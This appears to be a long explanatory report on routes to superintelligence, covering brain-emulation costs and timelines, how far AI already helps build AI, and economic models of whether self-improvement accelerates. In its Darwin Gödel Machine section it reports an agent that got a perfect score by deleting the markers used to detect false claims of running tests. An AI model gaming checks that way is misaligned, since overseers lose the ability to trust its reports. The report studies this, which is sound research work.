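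The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, for the first worm, to about $100 per neuron for recent maps of small animals. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require another 10,000-fold reduction, to about one cent per neuron. An emulation would also require experiments to learn how the neurons behave, which these figures don't include.

### From a copied person to a superintelligence

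A perfect emulation of an ordinary person would be no more intelligent than that person. It could become superintelligent if its owners ran it faster, copied it or edited it.

Speeding up an emulation may be harder than it sounds. The Fudan model was slow mainly because its processors spent their time waiting for messages from one another. If an emulation updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, it would have to finish each update in 100 nanoseconds to think 1,000 times faster than a person. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so signals could barely cross a large data centre, and adding processors would only spread the emulation over a greater distance. Much more compact computers, or a model that needs fewer updates, would allow higher speeds.

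Copying has no such limit, and each copy would have the original's education and skills from the start. If the original was an excellent engineer, her copies could staff an institute. The obstacle is cost. Schons estimates that a human emulation with very simple neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors, largely because of the memory it takes up. The cluster of 200,000 chips considered earlier could therefore run only ten copies of the engineer. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, each copy would cost $40,000 an hour.

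Editing an emulation could produce a better kind of mind. Engineers might enlarge parts of the cortex or change the rules by which connections strengthen. They could save a copy before each change, test 100 versions side by side and keep the best, which nobody could do with living people. If emulations are conscious, each failed version might be a person who suffers.

Engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it works, but they would need that understanding to edit it. An emulation would make the brain much easier to study, because researchers could observe every neuron and repeat any experiment exactly. But they would still have to find out which changes help, and a change that improves memory might damage judgement. Running emulations faster and making many copies could therefore produce superintelligence well before anyone knew how to improve the quality of their thinking.

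### The last technology to arrive

Bostrom argued that the speed of this transition depends on which necessary technology matures last. If computing power matures last, emulation would arrive gradually. Researchers would already have a scan and a working model, but human emulations would at first be slow and expensive. Genewein and colleagues estimated that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the emulated engineer's cost would take 17 years to fall from $40,000 an hour to $40, and the decline would be publicly visible.

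If the model of the neuron came last instead, scans would already be in storage, and years of progress in chips would have created a hardware overhang. Once somebody found the right equations, a stored scan could become a running mind within days. If computing had become 1,000 times cheaper by then, the money that buys 200,000 chips today would pay for 10,000 emulations at once instead of ten.

This sudden version requires someone to scan a human brain before knowing how to run it, which seems unlikely because the scan would cost around $100 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues want to prove their methods on small animals first, partly to justify spending so much on mammals. If funders follow that advice, the human scan will come last, after a good model of the neuron exists.

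A human scan would be hard to rush or hide. Wellcome's plan for the mouse required 20 electron microscopes running for five years. At the same rate per unit of volume, 20,000 of them would take 14 years to scan a human brain. Faster microscopes would shorten this, but the project would still need a large supply of specialised machines. Emulated mice would probably appear first, too. The sudden scenario becomes more plausible if scanning gets so cheap that hospitals or universities map human brains for other reasons.

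### Could the attempt produce brain-like AI first?

Bostrom worried that research on emulation might succeed only partly. Scientists could learn enough about the cortex to build a powerful brain-like AI long before they could copy a person. He considered this kind of AI the most dangerous, since it would be neither well understood nor human.

Eth replied that the outcome depends on which tools improve. He argued that much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells, so emulation probably requires nanoscale probes to monitor neurons from within a living brain. Brain-like AI needs less detail, so better probes would favour emulation. Eth also thought it safer for emulation to come before AI designed from scratch, because emulated people who thought faster and better than we do could manage the later transition more carefully.

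The first part of his reply looks weaker now. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to get the molecular detail by staining dead tissue, so emulation may not depend on the probes. And any tool that shows how living neurons learn would also help someone who only wants the learning rule. The current plan for emulation requires researchers to discover general rules that link structure to function, the kind of knowledge Bostrom feared would leak.

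Some supporters of emulation want this spillover. Schons describes emulations as a way to study nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". In *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026), the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, lists AI based on human brain functions among the possible benefits.

So far, though, AI engineers have learned little from connectomes that they didn't already know. Mineault notes that the wiring of the fly's eye closely resembles a convolutional network, which engineers have used for decades to process images. The danger is greatest if Byrnes is right that the cortex runs one compact algorithm, because a partial success might then reveal everything that matters.

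Schons also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce any particular person's memories or personality. Such a mind would fall somewhere between a copied human and a brain-like AI. Anyone who would trust an emulation because the person it copies was trustworthy would have much less reason to trust a composite.

### Emulation's timetable and AI's

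Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish in three to eight years, given about $100 million. He thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute also says human emulation is probably a few decades away, but this isn't an independent estimate, since one of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 report.

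Eon is far more ambitious and plans to emulate a mouse brain by 2028. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by then. Eon would therefore need either to find a much faster way to map the wiring or to guess most of it. If it guessed, the result would be closer to the Fudan simulation than to an emulation.

The largest AI organisations hope to match human intelligence within ten years, more than a decade before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. These are goals rather than forecasts. However, AI companies have far more money and staff than brain emulation projects. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

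Advanced AI might bring emulation sooner by automating the analysis and designing better experiments. Schons doubts that the whole process would speed up as much as the analysis, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be grown, preserved, stained and imaged. Emulation is therefore likely to produce the first superintelligence only if AI stalls for decades or governments hold it back.

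## How far does AI already build better AI?

Staff at today's AI companies use their current language model to write code, prepare data and run experiments for the next one. The phrase "self-improving AI" suggests a single program that rewrites its own source code, but a language model's abilities are stored in billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to make a model smarter by editing them one at a time. Companies train new models instead. Genewein and colleagues explain that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers only to the structure of this loop, in which AI is both a tool and a product of the research.

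In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term more narrowly, for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. They say nobody has achieved this yet. Some disagreements about whether self-improvement has begun are therefore only about definitions.

### From proofs to tests

Some researchers have tried to design a program that really does rewrite itself. The purest design is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It begins with a program for some task, a formal description of its own code, hardware and surroundings, and a measure of reward. While it works on the task, it also searches for proofs about itself. It may replace any part of its code, including the proof search, once it has proved that:

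expected reward after switching now > expected reward from continuing to search

The right-hand side includes the value of better rewrites the machine might find later, so the machine won't accept a small gain that would rule out a larger one.

Proof is a very demanding standard because the formal description has to be complete and correct. Genewein and colleagues also note that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what the machine can prove, so it may have to pass up a useful change. In practice, nobody can prove that a change to a neural network will make it better at repairing software, but anyone can test the change by counting how many repairs succeed.

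The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, relies on such trials. It is a collection of coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. The collection starts with one simple agent and grows by repeating four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the collection, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
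2. The parent's records of failed tasks go to a language model, which suggests a change to the parent's software.
3. The parent makes the change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the collection along with its score.

Agents with good scores have more descendants, but weaker ones stay in the collection because a change that is useless now may help later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the researchers' sample from SWE-bench, a test that uses real bug reports, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had acquired better tools for viewing and editing files, and they made several attempts at a task before choosing one. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the changes or when the system kept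 only its latest version, so both self-modification and the varied collection contributed.

The system improved its agents' tools and working habits, but the language model inside them stayed the same throughout. Because the system relied on testing, agents could also raise their scores without doing the task better, which requiring proof would have prevented. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent earned a perfect score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect such claims.

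### Better code, better data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues describe three mechanisms by which AI can improve AI, and compare them to the ways human abilities have grown.

The first, which they compare to genetic evolution, is better code and designs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an example. An engineer gives it a working program and an automatic way to score alternatives. Google's Gemini models suggest edits, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become examples for the next round of suggestions.

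Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve several of its own systems:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres.
- Faster code for multiplying large matrices sped up that operation by 23% and cut the time needed to train Gemini by 1%.
- Changes to low-level code for attention, the transformer's method of comparing words, made that code up to 32.5% faster.
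- A simplified circuit removed unnecessary bits from part of a forthcoming AI chip.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so by speeding up Gemini's training it helped to produce its own successor. But a 1% saving only shortens a 100-day training run to 99 days. The method also needs a score that a computer can calculate, so it suits a scheduling rule much better than a question such as which research programme a company should fund.

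The second mechanism is better data, which Genewein and colleagues compare to culture. It includes any output that saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or a worked solution. AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself, and language models can also learn from their own successful work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how an intermediate version of its R1 model generated many solutions to reasoning problems. The company kept about 600,000 good examples and used them to train the final version. Without this filtering, the final model would have learned the earlier model's mistakes too.

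Data can also pass from one generation of AI models to the next through the public internet. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites GitHub's count of 7.38 billion code submissions in September 2026, more than five times the count a year earlier. People and coding agents increasingly write this code together, and AI developers select some of it to train new models.

The third mechanism is division of labour. If specialised agents can do a job with fewer resources, the resources saved can be used to run more agents, which can then specialise further. Anthropic's experiment with a team of research agents comes close to this. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where 0% is the performance of the weak supervisor alone and 100% is that of the strong model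 when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing.

Anthropic acknowledges that people chose the problem and the scoring method, and that the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The experiment also fits the third mechanism only loosely. Genewein and colleagues think groups of AI agents currently benefit mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial. Nobody has yet shown a team of agents that becomes steadily more capable by reinvesting what it saves.

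### What the laboratories report

AI companies have begun to publish figures for how much of their research AI does. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure counts only production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and some of the rest comes from other automatic tools. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

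Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure who decided what to build, which the share of code doesn't show. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic graded its research and development from Slack messages and other internal records. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

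OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

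OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. This total includes agents working in parallel for one person, and a day of agent time may achieve much more or much less than a day of human work.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 80% of merged code (Anthropic, May 2026) | Lines of production code traceable to Claude |
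| 26% of research and development (Anthropic, August 2026) | Work that Claude mostly completes from a general request, under supervision |
| 3.1 agent-days per human day (OpenAI, August 2026) | Running time of agents |
| "Research intern" (OpenAI, September 2026) | Ability to do well-defined tasks, some as long as a few days |

These figures all come from the companies themselves and aren't comparable. A researcher might let Claude write nearly every line of a program while making every decision about it. That work would score high on the first measure and low on the second. The table therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI has automated more of its research.

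Anthropic's tests on fixed tasks are easier to interpret. The company asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so a score of 52 doesn't mean the model can make real training 52 times faster. The test does show that Claude became much better within a year at reaching a goal someone else had set.

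Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The models may be useful for catching mistakes, but these results don't show that their judgement matches that of Anthropic's researchers.

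### A test based on a public contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In 2025 Bingchen Zhao and colleagues turned 19 successive records into tasks. An agent received the code for one record and had to match the next, sometimes with hints ranging from a description of the improvement to an outline of the program. The agents struggled even with detailed hints. Models have improved much since then, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline.

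### Why more code need not mean faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Producing eight times as much good code would speed up research by less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 40 writing code and 60 choosing experiments, waiting for results and checking them. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes 5 days and the whole project takes 65, which is about 1.5 times faster. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

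Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but because nobody would otherwise have made them, they didn't bring the next model forward by four years.

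Staff surveys have a different weakness, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, reports that the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. The tools of early 2025 are out of date, but people may still make this mistake. When METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

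### Has the pace of progress changed?

Progress in the models is a better measure than code or opinion. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In May, Todd also thought, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

METR reached a different conclusion on 5 November, after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence in the public version of METR's report is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score had risen 1.9 times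 as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The answer depends partly on which models analysts include and when they think the new trend began. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. In the spring, Anthropic's index showed an acceleration of about 1.9 times if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 and about 4.3 times if it began with Opus 4.6, though the later start left very few models to fit.

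METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

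The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But some well-informed people had expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, cites Ryan Greenblatt's earlier prediction of a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

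Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks, and pointed to METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

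METR was able to compare the private evidence with what Anthropic had told the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. This is an example of a problem that CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raises in *When AI Builds AI*: nearly all the evidence about automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

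A doubled pace also doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier. Sunehag proposes a stricter test of recursive self-improvement, in which each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. A company could fail this test and still speed up for a while if its agents used more and more computation for each improvement while its researchers spent less time on it.

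## When does self-improvement accelerate, and when does it die out?

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's premises imply that each machine can design a better one, but not how long the work takes, so they allow progress either to speed up or to slow down. For example, a machine might need a year to design a successor that is 10% better at design. If each further 10% gain is 20% harder to find than the last, the successor needs 1.2 ÷ 1.1 years, or about 13 months, to design the next machine, and each later generation takes longer still. If each gain is only 5% harder, the successor needs about eleven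 and a half months, and the generations keep getting shorter.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and adds that even full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee an explosion, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the researchers improve.

### From Jones's equation to a threshold

Economists already had an equation for this contest between better researchers and harder problems. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain economic growth, and researchers now apply it to AI:

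progress in A per year = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number usually produces less than twice the progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by 52%.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would improve A by the same percentage every year. With β at 0.4, the team's annual percentage gain drops by 24% each time A doubles.

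So far the researchers are people, and their number doesn't depend on A. If AI does all the research, better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, so labour grows in step with efficiency:

L = C × A

C stands for the stock of computers, which stays fixed. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

progress in A per year = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A turns progress into percentage growth, which is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the percentage rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the percentage falls. Economists usually write the condition as a ratio called the returns to research effort:

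r = λ ÷ β, with acceleration when r is above 1

This ratio, r, is also the number of times A doubles when research input doubles. In a fully automated laboratory, one doubling of A doubles the workforce, and the larger workforce eventually doubles A another r times. Self-improvement therefore accelerates if r is greater than 1.

The exponent 1 + λ − β is a different quantity from r, although both pass 1 at the same point. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and r is 1.5. Anyone comparing them with Toby Ord's theoretical paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) should check which of the two his r refers to.

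### Two cases worked through

In the first case, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When A doubles, the workforce doubles too. The larger workforce raises progress by 52%, but the harder problems cut it by 24%. Together these effects make growth about 15% faster, so each doubling of A takes about 13% less time than the last.

With λ at 0.3 and the same β, doubling the workforce raises progress by only 23%. That isn't enough to make up for the harder problems, and each doubling takes about 7% more time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the two cases soon diverge:

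| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.4 (r = 1) | λ = 0.3, β = 0.4 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Twentieth doubling | 26 days | 12 months | 45 months |
| All twenty, a million-fold gain | 7.2 years | 20 years | 42 years |

In the first case, singular growth, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. No real machine could improve without limit, so the equation must stop being accurate before the 7.7 years are up. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for singular growth. Most other writers use it more loosely, for years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

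In the last case, progress slows but never stops. A human workforce of constant size facing the same β would need about 800 years for the million-fold gain, so AI labour helps greatly even when the feedback loop is too weak to make progress accelerate. "Dying out" refers to the rate of growth, and large gains can come before that rate becomes slow.

### How large is r?

Estimating r requires a record of research effort and of the progress it produced. The best record for software comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much playing strength each improvement adds. Researchers converted these gains into equivalent amounts of computing time and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just under the threshold,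 but the error is too large to rule out a value above it. Published estimates for the whole US economy are only about 0.25 to 0.32.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields closer to AI self-improvement: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could be above or below 1 in either.

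These intervals are wide because there was little data. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the papers published in each field. For progress they had only one average growth rate per field, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace. They began with a broad range of plausible values for r and used the data to narrow it, but one growth rate can't narrow it much.

Counting papers also misses ideas that cross from one field to another. For example, transformers rely on residual connections, which let information skip a layer of the network. That idea was heavily inspired by work on computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out.

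Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure based on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. They give the growth rates as continuous rates, so 1.1 means that efficiency tripled each year:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The bottom line combines growth in computing power (1.3) and staff (0.85), weighted roughly by how OpenAI divided its research spending between them, and comes out just below 1. But OpenAI also used ideas from universities, where staff and computing power probably grew more slowly. Including universities would lower the measured growth in effort and so raise r.

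| What researchers measured | r |
|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 |
| OpenAI, 2022–2025 | About 0.96 |
| Three fields of AI, from counts of papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |

The estimates for AI software fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. They also assume that an automated laboratory needs to increase only its research labour. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if it also needs more computing power for experiments, the effective returns could fall by two-thirds, which would put all of their estimates below 1.

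### The case that an explosion is possible

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take the higher estimates as preliminary evidence that an explosion could happen. Their coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two other coauthors, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had already reached a similar conclusion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, so the two papers aren't independent.

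Their argument starts with the size of the workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of one. In one set of research tasks, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as a day's work, then:

10^13 ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers

Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. They also assume an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Even the low figure, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

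They then estimate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so the first doubling takes that long. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, after which a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

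The first 17 months would be less dramatic than the tenfold figure suggests. Nine doublings would take a little over three years at today's pace, so the laboratory would have roughly halved the time. The larger effects would come later, if r stayed as high.

The timetable is also less certain than the conclusion that progress would accelerate. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope the ratio of λ to β is reasonably accurate even if neither number is, but the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between the two numbers. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

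Chan and colleagues list other ways that estimates of r could be wrong. Some progress credited to software may have depended on growing computing power, as the gains from the transformer did, in which case the estimates are too high. But most estimates omit improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low. Counting the copies of a more capable AI may also understate its value, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

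Even if r is below 1, automation could be harmful and could set off a burst of very rapid progress before the loop begins to fade, because the workforce might grow enormously when AI first replaces people. In the case with λ at 0.3 and β at 0.4, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about eight times faster. Each doubling would then take 7% longer than the last, but ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, would still take less than two years. These figures assume that so many researchers could usefully work in parallel.

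### How strong is the loop today?

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour, computing hardware and other outside inputs stay fixed. AI companies have been adding all of these, so METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed doesn't show that such acceleration has begun. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

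Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how much AI would have to help its developers for the loop to sustain itself. Their condition amounts to:

r × s > 1

Here s is the number of times research effort doubles when algorithmic efficiency doubles. It equals 1 in Chan and colleagues' model, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. It can be lower while people still do part of the work.

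They set r at 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and research resources had roughly tripled each year. To estimate s, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index. The historical relationship between computing power and the index implies that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For research effort to double as well, each point has to raise it by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Under this model, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

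The gain so far appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time hadn't shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. If AI had only doubled productivity, each point would have raised it by about 4%. Engineers' productivity also tends to rise more than research output does.

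But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming much more useful, so the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones did. The staff who later told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive were using a newer internal model. An increase from 4 times to 12 times would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model were less than about 7 points better. The two surveys may not have measured the same thing, and neither is strong evidence, but they show how quickly the answer could change.

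The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that recent algorithmic progress has been tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research resources still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the observed 9%. With progress of 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would rise to about 18%. The calculation is useful mainly for showing what companies should measure, and they already have much of the data.

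### Why both results can be true

Chan and colleagues describe a future in which AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues describe the present. Their results fit the same formula, although they measure research effort slightly differently. A gain of 9% a point against a threshold of 15% means s is a little under 0.6 today. If r is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the loop has slightly more than half the strength it needs.

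With Ho and Whitfill's average λ and β, r is instead about 1.4. Multiplying this by today's s gives roughly 0.8, still too low for self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation would raise s to 1 and the product to 1.4. On these numbers, progress would begin to accelerate once s passed about 0.7, when people could still be doing a substantial part of the work. But if r is really 0.8, even full automation wouldn't be enough unless greater intelligence raised s above 1.

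Full automation is still some way off. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee. In an Epoch AI article the month before, its researchers David Owen and Lynette Bye answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research.

The loop may also speed up only part of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. An AI could get steadily better at making training more efficient but improve much more slowly at work that is harder to check. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate without producing superintelligence.

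Even a narrow acceleration could be short. If code already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others. They therefore expect growth spurts that fade when the parts AI helps with most have little room left to improve.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but disputes that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and finds the evidence philosophers have offered for it weak.

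David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always leads to at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he said that a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Alan Turing to invent a computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of improvement.

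Bostrom's argument has a similar weakness. In his model of an explosion, recalcitrance falls as the system becomes more intelligent, so intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. In Jones's terms, this means setting β to 0. Bostrom based the assumption of falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, supposing that roughly constant effort had kept computers improving, but that effort rose about 18-fold.

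Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad argues that AI researchers will also face diminishing returns, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

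He is right that AI can't make the difficulty disappear, but the loop only requires research effort to grow faster than the difficulty. In his own example, Moore's law, chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or roughly 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings of capacity, a return far above 1, even though each researcher was achieving much less by the end. Better chips didn't automatically supply more chip designers, so progress didn't explode, but better AI does supply more researchers if AI does the research.

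Another of Thorstad's objections is harder to answer. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other tasks, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. Supporters of the loop can reply that greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more AI researchers, even if none of them becomes smarter. But more researchers can't always make up for a lack of ability, and Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. If the important discoveries require smarter researchers and AI becomes smarter only slowly, s could remain below 1 after full automation.

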